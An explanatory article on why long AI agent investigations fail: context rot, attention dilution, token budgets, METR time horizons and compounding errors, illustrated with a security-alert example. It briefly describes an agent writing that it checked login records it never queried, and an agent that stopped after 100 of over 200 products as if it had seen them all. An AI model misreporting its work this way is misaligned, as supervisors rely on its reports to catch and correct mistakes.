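# Long AI agent investigations: context loss, hallucination, token budgets and human steering through visible reasoning

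## How an AI agent runs a long investigation

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as searching a database or running a command on a computer, reads the result, and chooses again until it has an answer. Companies use agents to investigate security alerts and faults in running software, and researchers use them to search the literature and debug experiments. A simple question may take a handful of actions, but a long investigation can take hundreds, and the agent may lose track of evidence it read earlier, state findings that the evidence does not support, or drift from the original question. Limiting how much text an agent may process and shortening its record of earlier steps keep long runs affordable, but can also remove something the agent later needs. People supervising an agent rely largely on the reasoning it writes during the investigation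 to notice and correct problems.

### One alert, followed through

The messaging company Slack uses agents to investigate alerts on its own infrastructure, and one of its cases provides the outline of a typical run. In *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents*, Slack describes an alert set off by a sequence of commands that can indicate a break-in. The commands turned out to belong to a legitimate monitoring job, but the agent's investigation found an exposed credential (a secret, such as a password or access key, that lets a program log in elsewhere) further up the chain of programs that had led to them. Slack published this conclusion, but the individual queries and results that follow are a hypothetical illustration of how an agent could reach it.

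The agent starts by asking whether an intruder ran a set of suspicious commands. Every program on a computer has a parent, the program that launched it, and security logs record both. The agent first looks up the parent of the suspicious commands and finds a diagnostic tool. This suggests routine monitoring, in which case the same commands should appear at regular intervals. The agent then retrieves every occurrence on that machine over the past thirty days and finds one every fifteen minutes. An intruder could imitate a schedule, though, so the agent makes a third query, for the parent of the diagnostic tool. The log entry it gets back contains the full command that launched the tool, including a password in the parameters.

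The agent now has good evidence that the answer to the original question is no. It has also found a new problem, because anyone who can list the programs running on that machine, with their parameters, can read the password. The agent uses its fourth query to look for other places where someone has used the password.

### The loop, and a model that keeps nothing

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, write a run of this kind as an alternating sequence:

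τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₙ, oₙ)

Each aᵢ is what the model writes at step i, its reasoning together with the tool call, and each oᵢ is the observation, the result that the tool returns. In the alert, a₁ holds the thought that the parent program matters and the query for it, and o₁ is the log entry for the diagnostic tool. One pass through reasoning, action and result is a step. In the plainest design, ReAct, the model produces each output from the question q and everything that has happened since, so the probability of the run is a product:

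p(τ | q) = π(a₁ | q) × π(a₂ | q, a₁, o₁) × … × π(aₙ | q, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the model, which assigns a probability to its next output given the text to the right of the bar. Observations appear only to the right because the model does not produce them. Each output the model writes becomes part of the text that all its later outputs are conditioned on. If the agent had misread the first log entry, the misreading would have been part of the text the model used to generate every later query.

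That text grows with every step. Model interfaces are essentially stateless, so on each call the model has only what it learnt in training and what the call contains. The harness, the software around the model, runs each query, appends the result to the record, and sends the record back with the next call. Before the agent can make its fourth query, the harness has to resend the instructions, the alert, and the first three queries with their results. Some providers store the conversation on their own servers or cache the computation for the unchanged part of the text, which saves time and money, but the model still works from the same text.

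Whatever the harness leaves out is therefore gone as far as the model is concerned. Suppose it drops o₂, the list of occurrences, to save room. At the next step the model's only evidence for the fifteen-minute schedule is whatever its own earlier output recorded about it, and unless the harness leaves a note, there is no sign that a list ever existed. Sun and colleagues allow for this with one more symbol. If Hᵢ is the complete history before step i, the model's next output depends on F(Hᵢ):

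π(aᵢ | q, F(Hᵢ))

In their own system, F replaces finished subtasks with short summaries, but it could be any rule for trimming the record. In the plain ReAct design, F leaves the record unchanged.

### The terms, taken from the example

Models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, and the context window is the largest context the model accepts, counted in tokens. The second query in the example shows how quickly the context can approach that limit. One occurrence every fifteen minutes for thirty days makes 2,880 log entries. Assuming a modest sixty tokens per entry, that single result takes about 173,000 tokens, more than half of the 327,680 that Sun and colleagues allowed for the longest context in their experiments. A better query would have returned only the number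 of entries, which takes far fewer tokens.

The chain of thought is the text in which the model reasons before it acts or answers. In this example, it is the remark that a monitoring job ought to run on a schedule. Some providers hide the chain of thought or show a summary instead.

A hallucination is a statement that the model presents as fact but that its evidence does not support. If the agent never queried the login records but wrote in its final report on the alert that it had checked them and found nothing unusual, that would be a hallucination even if the records were clean. A false conclusion is not a hallucination if the agent's evidence supports it, as could happen if an intruder had tampered with the process log.

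Drift is a gradual departure from the goal, instructions or manner that the agent began with. The agent would be drifting if it found one password, then spent the next eighty steps auditing how the whole company stores its passwords and never reported on the alert. Drift is hard to identify because the first move, turning to the password, was a good one. Slack's investigation also turned from the command to the credential, and this led to its most useful finding. Whether a change of direction counts as drift depends on what the person who set the task wanted, which cannot be determined from the log.

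### Steps, context length and elapsed time

A run can be "long" because it has many steps, uses a large context, or takes many hours. These often go together, but not always, and treating them as one quantity causes much confusion about agents.

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to how much text the model has in front of it, as experiments by Sun and colleagues show. They trained the same 36-billion-parameter model in two ways and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults for an agent to repair. One version kept its entire history, up to 327,680 tokens, and averaged 55.4 tool calls per task. The other could move a subtask into a temporary context and bring back only a summary. Its active context was limited to 32,768 tokens, a tenth as much, yet it averaged 96.5 calls. The two repaired nearly the same share of the faults, 57.4% and 58.0%. On BrowseComp-Plus,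 a set of research questions that require searching a fixed collection of documents, the agent with the smaller context again made more calls (19.2 against 10.2) and also answered more questions correctly (62.0% against 54.0%).

Context length also differs from the total text that passes through the model. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens and the harness removes nothing, the context holds about 200,000 tokens at the end. But because the harness resends the history with each call, the model receives roughly ten million tokens over the whole run.

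Elapsed time also depends on how long each step takes and whether steps run one after another or at the same time. A step that starts a two-hour test adds two hours to the run but perhaps only one line to the context. PagerDuty (2026), a company whose software alerts engineers to outages, found that the order of work mattered for an agent that investigates failures in running services. The agent's first version tested possible causes one after another, and an incident with three or four candidates could take more than ten minutes. If separate agents test the candidates at the same time, the results take only as long as the slowest test, although the total number of steps may be the same. A supervisor then has less time to catch a mistake and has to watch several lines of reasoning at once.

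### How long the tasks have become

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks uses none of these three quantities. It counts the time that a human expert would need. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times; where it lacks reliable times, it falls back on estimates. An agent then attempts each task in six independent runs. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the curve has the form

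P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls away. At t = h the chance is one half.

An agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks that take people about two hours. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's example, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. Unattended running time is a separate measure, so it can be much longer than the horizon. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's statement in late 2025 that its model Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours.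 METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the same period, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes.

METR's idea of a long task fits investigations well. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. The third query in the alert also made sense only with knowledge of the earlier steps. A thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task under METR's definition, because many people could divide the work.

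*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's horizon estimates rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview then reached roughly 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

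The recent values are much less certain than the early ones. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. In January METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models fail. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

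METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. A work week is well beyond the 16-hour mark, and the human times for the added tasks are themselves estimates, so the figure is better evidence that time horizons are growing than of their exact length. The models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff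 considered none of the results useful.

Agents' time horizons are shorter on everyday work inside AI companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reaches the same success rate on 4-hour tasks. Part of the gap exists because METR's tasks are self-contained and software can score them, and because the people who set the human times lacked background knowledge that an employee would have. Real investigations are messier than METR's tasks, so a multi-day time horizon doesn't necessarily mean that an agent can work alone for days.

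According to OpenAI figures reported in the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), agents in November completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and the agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day.

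Nobody can read every line of that much work. A supervisor who comes back to the security alert after two hundred steps has to find out what the agent has forgotten, and whether the fifteen-minute schedule is still in its context. The draft report may contain something the agent made up, such as a check of login records that it never ran. It may no longer be clear whether the agent is pursuing the intruder or the company's passwords. The supervisor also needs to know whether they can spot any of this from the text on the screen while there is still time to act.

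## Why longer contexts make models less accurate

A model's accuracy tends to fall as its context grows, often long before the window is full. Researchers call this context rot. It is one form of context loss, in which an agent can no longer use information it once had. For example, an agent at step two hundred can fail to use the fifteen-minute schedule even though it is still in the context. Experiments have shown the decline in many models, but researchers still disagree about why it happens. The main proposed causes are how a model spreads its attention over the text, the position of the relevant passage, and a shortage of long texts in training.

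### How attention divides its weight

Models relate tokens to one another through a calculation called attention. To produce the next token, the model computes a list of numbers, called the query, for the current position. Every token in the context has its own list, called the key. The model multiplies the query with each key to get a score, which is higher when the two match more closely. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, which the model uses to average the information the tokens carry. In each of the model's layers, many units called heads do this in parallel.

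Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the weight on the relevant text as

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

where s* is the score of the relevant text and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. The weights over the whole context add up to one. Since e^(sⱼ) is never zero, every token added to the context takes some weight from the others, however little.

Suppose one token is relevant and has a score of 6.9, while every irrelevant token has a score of 0. Because e^6.9 is about 1,000 and e^0 is 1, the weight on the relevant token is about 1,000 / (1,000 + the number of irrelevant tokens). If we add four tokens that resemble the relevant one so closely that they get the same score, each adds another 1,000 to the denominator.

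| Irrelevant tokens | Weight on the relevant token | Weight with four rivals added |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 7% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1% |

The fall from 91% to 1% is due to attention dilution. The relevant token matches the query as well as before, but more tokens share the attention weight. To keep half of the weight, its score has to exceed the others by roughly the natural logarithm of their number, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains. The required lead is 6.9 among a thousand tokens and 13.8 among a million.

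Rivals reduce accuracy in short contexts too, since each one has as much effect as a thousand irrelevant tokens. Longer contexts also tend to contain closer rivals. The highest score among the wrong candidates rises with the number of candidates, and *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) uses this to derive a lower bound on failure.

Attention dilution can be proved mathematically, but its effect on answers is uncertain. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves that if a model's attention scores cannot exceed a fixed limit, no token can keep nearly all the weight once the sequence is long enough. It also points out that dilution does not necessarily change a layer's output, because the irrelevant tokens may contribute little to the average and the model rescales the result afterwards.

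Models also give attention to tokens that carry no useful information. The first few tokens of a context often act as an attention sink, which absorbs attention when nothing else matches well. *FocuSFT* (2026) measured this on a 4,096-token sample from an agent's run. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context. A training method designed to counter dilution raised that share to 41.4%. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a sink that takes half the attention is more harmful at a million tokens than at four thousand, because the other half has to cover far more text.

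Changing the calculation itself may help. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) considers multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the amount of text, which widens the gap between the best match and the rest. It also considers shortlisting documents first, which leaves most of the text out of the calculation.

### Position and training

Early work on long contexts focused on the position of the relevant text. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin et al., 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and the experimenters varied that passage's position. Accuracy was usually highest when the passage was near the beginning or end of the context and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions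 correctly when given only the right passage and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the answer in the middle, it could do worse than with none.

Liu and colleagues then tested almost nothing but search, by asking models to return the value stored under a random key among as many as 300 key-value pairs. Claude 1.3 did this nearly perfectly, but the longer-context version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 45.6% when the pair was in the worst position. Putting the request before the data as well as after it raised that score to 100%, but hardly changed the results on the Wikipedia questions.

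Later experiments confirmed that position can matter, but they did not always find that models did worst with facts in the middle. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and on long inputs they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) compared 11 positions in a search task and found no notable difference. A supervisor therefore cannot assume that a model will overlook the middle of an investigation and remember its opening.

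One explanation for position effects is that models get too little training on long texts, and some evidence supports it. Liu and colleagues tested Flan-UL2, which was trained on inputs of at most 2,048 tokens. Within that length, its accuracy differed by only 1.9 percentage points between the best and worst answer positions, but on longer inputs it dropped when the answer was in the middle. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that further training a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic questions, whose answers lay in short segments of 4,000- to 32,000-token contexts, greatly reduced the loss in the middle. Training can therefore weaken the effect, but it remains a conjecture that too little training caused it, because extra training might also compensate for a weakness with another cause.

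### Length or competing text

A longer context usually contains more distracting material as well as more tokens, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes models less accurate. Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications, tried to separate the two effects by giving 18 models the same task and changing only the amount of surrounding text. In the main experiment, a model had to find one sentence in a long collection of essays or scientific papers. For example, it was asked "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" and had to find the sentence saying that the advice was to write every week.

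Accuracy fell with length, and it fell faster when the question shared less wording with the sentence containing the answer. Chroma then added distractors, such as a sentence about the best writing tip from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, whereas GPT models often gave a confident wrong answer. The difference matters because someone supervising an agent can see an admission of failure but may not notice a false finding.

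In another experiment, Chroma asked 306 questions about chat histories. Each model received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did much better with the short version. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, replied that the full history lacked the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although both were there. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that models need help with retrieval, but it published its code so that others can repeat the tests. It also reported an unexpected result: all 18 models searched more accurately when the sentences around the target were in random order. Chroma does not explain what causes this or the general decline in accuracy.

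The full histories required the models to find the relevant parts as well as reason about them. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the difficulty of finding them. They put a problem's facts first and its question last, with filler in between, and checked separately whether the model could recite both word for word. With essays as filler and 30,000 tokens in total, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 out of 1,000 exam problems perfectly, as many as in the short version, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%.

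Replacing the essays with blank space reduced the damage but did not remove it. Du and colleagues then hid the filler from attention but left a gap in the position numbering, so the question still came 30,000 positions after the facts. Even so, Llama lost 21.1 percentage points on the exam questions and 50 on a task that required adding three numbers from a list of fifty. Hidden tokens cannot take any attention, so competition for attention cannot be the whole explanation. Larger commercial models did better, but Du and colleagues tested them only with blank space. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on the additions, and Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on the mathematics.

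Liu, who is not the Liu of *Lost in the Middle*, challenges the conclusion that length in itself reduces accuracy. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a context and asked for the code. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was 96% to 99% accurate when the filler was 32,000 tokens of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. When the filler was statements of the same form as the target, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

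The models did worse mostly because of statements that gave the river a different code. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models in the study were right at least 97% of the time when no statement contradicted the target, and 25% to 52% of the time when at least one did. The weight on the target also fell, from 0.51–0.77 in a short context to 0.17–0.31 among competing statements. That weight accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much worse the models did, while context length accounted for no more than 8%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did hardly any worse until the weight dropped to about 0.35, and then its losses rose steeply.

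When Liu hid neutral filler from attention, as Du and colleagues had done, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell by 46 points. Leaving the same filler visible did not lower accuracy. Hiding the filler therefore seems to lower accuracy in itself, probably because it leaves a gap between token positions, which does not occur in training. This weakens the best evidence that length alone reduces accuracy, but does not settle whether it does. Visible blank space lowered the same model's score on exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens, while ordinary neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Thousands of spaces in a row are also unusual text, so the larger drop can't be attributed to length alone either.

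Competing text is the better explanation for why models fail to look something up, at least in small models. Liu's retrieval study used models with no more than 3 billion parameters, and it measured attention without manipulating it, so it shows only that attention correlates with accuracy. Length may still harm reasoning in a way that lookup tasks don't reveal. Du and colleagues found that a model can recover some accuracy if it first recites the relevant facts and then works from the recitation alone. At 26,250 tokens, this raised one small model's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%.

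Removing most of the competing text may not restore accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) calculates that if a tenth of a 128,000-token context is irrelevant text that closely resembles the answer, that tenth accounts for about 97% of the competition from all irrelevant text. The first few similar passages reduce accuracy the most, and each further one reduces it by less, so an agent that removes half of them should expect only a small improvement.

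Investigations constantly produce such text. An agent that checks a server at steps 10, 40 and 90 has three statuses for it in the context, two of them out of date. In the Slack example, the 2,880 log entries would be fairly harmless if they all agreed, but a few that named a different parent program could mislead the agent about the one it was looking for.

Added text can also make a model lose track of information it has to carry from step to step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that processed 400 short records and numbered each one. Without added text, the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. When a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20 runs, although the model handled the records themselves about as well as before. The harness did not keep the old blocks, so halfway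 through the first 200 steps the typical context was only about 800 tokens longer than in the undisturbed runs. Adding a list of codes the model had already seen, which was meant to help, also broke the numbering in every run.

### From documents to agents

In all these experiments the model was given its text, whereas an agent has to choose what to read and collect it itself. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured how well agents perform as the amount to read grows. One of its 15 tasks asks the agent to find every final exam in a university's course pages and emails and enter the details in a spreadsheet. A program generates the courses, announcements and messages, so the experimenters can add more of them without changing the instruction.

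A script measures the size of each environment by making the tool calls needed to read it and counting the tokens returned. Zeng and colleagues used seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, and generated five versions of each task at every size, which gives 75 runs per model and size. Another script checks the finished spreadsheet or database, and the agent scores only if everything is right. The results for five of the seven models follow.

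| Model | Context window | Success at 8K | 32K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 45.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 44.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 32.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 16.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 38.7% | 13.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

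Some of the decline comes from deleted text rather than from attention, because the harness deleted the oldest text when a run outgrew the model's window. At an environment size of 128,000 tokens, Claude's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window, so it often had to look up the same things again. Gemini's success rate at that size was only a third of its rate in the smallest environment, but deletion is an unlikely explanation because its runs averaged 101,000 tokens, a tenth of its window.

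A bigger environment also means more work, even if the instruction stays the same. If an agent gets each entry in a spreadsheet right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete 10 entries without a mistake in 90% of its attempts and 100 entries in 37%. LOCA-bench cannot separate this effect from context rot, but it does show that the amount of text the model reads is part of the problem. When GPT-5.2 could write code that processed tool results and returned only the relevant parts, its success rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, although the code may also have made its searches more systematic.

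The individual failures resemble those a supervisor might see in an investigation. One agent looked through the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found none that met the criteria, and stopped as if it had seen them all. Most models read more as the environment grew, but only up to about 96,000 tokens, after which they left most of the additional material unread. Another agent correctly retrieved a vibration reading of 1.61 for a machine and later recorded it as 2.46. A third ignored an instruction to keep the column names in an existing file.

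### Accepted length and usable length

The models in these tests are no longer the newest, and at least one successor is much better at finding things in long contexts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on MRCR, a test in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. With eight such requests, Astra scored 100% on contexts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on contexts of 512,000 to one million. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. The software developer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing weakness of language models.

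For retrieval, the suggestion is plausible. MRCR contains many passages that closely resemble the target, the kind of text that made the small models fail in Liu's experiment, and Astra lost less than 4 points when the context doubled. But OpenAI ran the test itself, reported the best score at any effort setting, and gave no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini in its table. MRCR is also the only test in its long-context results, and it requires the model to reproduce an earlier reply. That is closer to the recitation that Llama did almost perfectly in Du and colleagues' experiment than to the reasoning it then got wrong. These figures suggest that very little of the decline Chroma measured in 2025 remains when Astra has to find and copy something, but they don't show how much remains when it has to gather evidence and draw conclusions.

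Artificial Analysis, which compares models, lists a context window of one million tokens for Astra, but a model cannot always make good use of all the text it accepts. The usable length is how much text the model can take while still doing a given task well enough, so it depends on the task and on how much loss the user can tolerate. If the limit is set where the success rate falls to half its level in the smallest environment, Gemini 3 Flash reached it at 96,000 tokens on LOCA-bench, despite having the largest window in the table. GPT-5.2 was still above half at 128,000 tokens, with a window less than half as large. A larger window also made little difference in a 2023 comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo and a version that accepted four times as much text had almost identical results on inputs short enough for both.

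A larger window prevents deletion as long as the run fits inside it. Claude and DeepSeek would have had less to look up again on LOCA-bench with larger windows. Even a million tokens can run out, and OpenAI has given Astra a way to keep notes and search its earlier contexts when that happens. Until the window fills, everything the agent has read stays in the context, including outdated statuses and mistaken guesses.

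## How errors build up from step to step

If the agent investigating the security alert names the wrong parent program at its first step, its second query looks for the wrong program, and the third builds on whatever the second returned. Even an agent that rarely makes mistakes will probably make at least one in several hundred steps. A simple formula shows how quickly the risk adds up, but it doesn't account for experimental findings that some models make more errors once their context contains errors, and that agents can sometimes notice and repair a mistake.

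### The simple model

Let p be the probability that an agent gets a step right. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make two simplifying assumptions. The first is that p is the same at every step, whatever happened before. The second is that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps only if it gets every one of them right:

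P(success over n steps) = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

To find the number of steps that the agent completes with probability s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), or

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5 and ln(s) is −0.693. If p is 0.99, ln(p) is −0.01005 and the agent gets through 69 steps. If p is 0.999, it gets through 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% probability | Steps completed with 80% probability | Chance of completing 200 steps |
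|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | almost none |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 98% |

When the step accuracy p is close to 1, the 50% length is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the length ten times as long, though it barely changes the score on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues asked several models to look up and add as many numbers as they could in one response. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120. Under the simple model, step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.81% would produce that eighteenfold difference.

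### Whether the error rate stays constant

Toby Ord applied the same model to METR's time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He counted minutes of human working time instead of steps and assumed that each minute carries the same risk of failure. An agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, and the chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether we treat it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

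If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon, since ln(0.8) is about a third of ln(0.5). METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Agents therefore fail on moderately short tasks more often than a constant risk would imply, given how well they do on longer ones.

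Later analysts therefore fitted a more flexible curve, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here S(t) is the chance of succeeding at a task of length t, and s now sets the time scale. The risk of failure per minute is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. The analyst Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the risk probably falls.

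The curve doesn't establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 99.9% of the time on the other half. At the first step, its average error rate is about 5%. After 20 steps, 88% of the runs on hard tasks have failed, but only 2% of the runs on easy ones. Most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average error rate has dropped to 1.2% even though the agent has not become more reliable on any task. Real tasks may well differ this much, since GPT-5 always succeeded on some of METR's tasks near its horizon and always failed on others. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by running the same task repeatedly or by designing an experiment in which every step is equally hard.

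### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues gave a model a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The model needed no outside knowledge or plan, because the dictionary was in its context and the experimenters told it which word to use.

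Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main experiment, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Models did either the lookups or the additions almost perfectly when that was the only task. The difficulty came from keeping track of the total while looking things up.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, contrary to the simple model. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. Old errors were therefore not counted again on later turns, so the decline means that the models made new errors more often.

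Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused this drop in accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were right, which points to context length. It fell further when more of them were wrong, although the context stayed about the same length. This second effect is self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

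Larger models overcame the first effect but not the second. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose. This may be because training teaches models to continue a text in the most likely way. After a series of correct answers, that is another correct answer, and after a series of mistakes it may be another mistake. A larger model may be better at picking up either pattern.

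The Qwen3 models did not show self-conditioning in thinking mode, in which they reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern is in its context. Or the model may approach each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found no references to earlier answers.

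The experiment does not decide between these explanations, but another test gives some support to the second. When Sinha and colleagues gave a Gemma3 model only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer. This worked because the model needed only the last total and the next word. In the security alert, keeping only recent turns could remove the fifteen-minute schedule from the context.

An investigation also differs from a running sum because its steps vary in difficulty and the agent decides what to do next, sometimes with several reasonable choices. To find out whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of general research questions, 33% on the shopping tasks of WebShop and 48% on the simulated household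 tasks of ALFWorld. These figures are only suggestive, because the researchers looked for annotations in which an agent kept repeating its mistakes, and an agent may do that simply because it can't find a better option.

### Wrong solutions in the context of reasoning models

Thinking does not protect a model from every kind of error in its context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two incorrect solutions, and told them to check the solutions before writing their own. Qwen3-32B answered 57.6% of 132 difficult science questions correctly with no earlier solution, 34.2% with one wrong solution and 23.3% with two.

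The strongest models' scores fell much less. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one wrong solution lowered GPT-5's score from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 94.2% to 90.4%. On some of the other problem sets, their scores did not fall.

The two studies probably disagree about Qwen3 because they put different kinds of error in the context. Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals, which contain no reasoning to copy. Cheng and colleagues inserted full attempts at the same problem, taken from a group of strong open models. They tested for copying with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they measured how similar two solutions were by counting the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. Models' solutions were closer to a wrong attempt when the models had seen it than when they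 had not. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect.

An investigating agent is in a similar position if its harness keeps its earlier reasoning. If the agent first attributes the suspicious commands to an intruder and then rejects the idea, that explanation stays in the context and may still influence which queries the agent thinks of.

### Step count and context length

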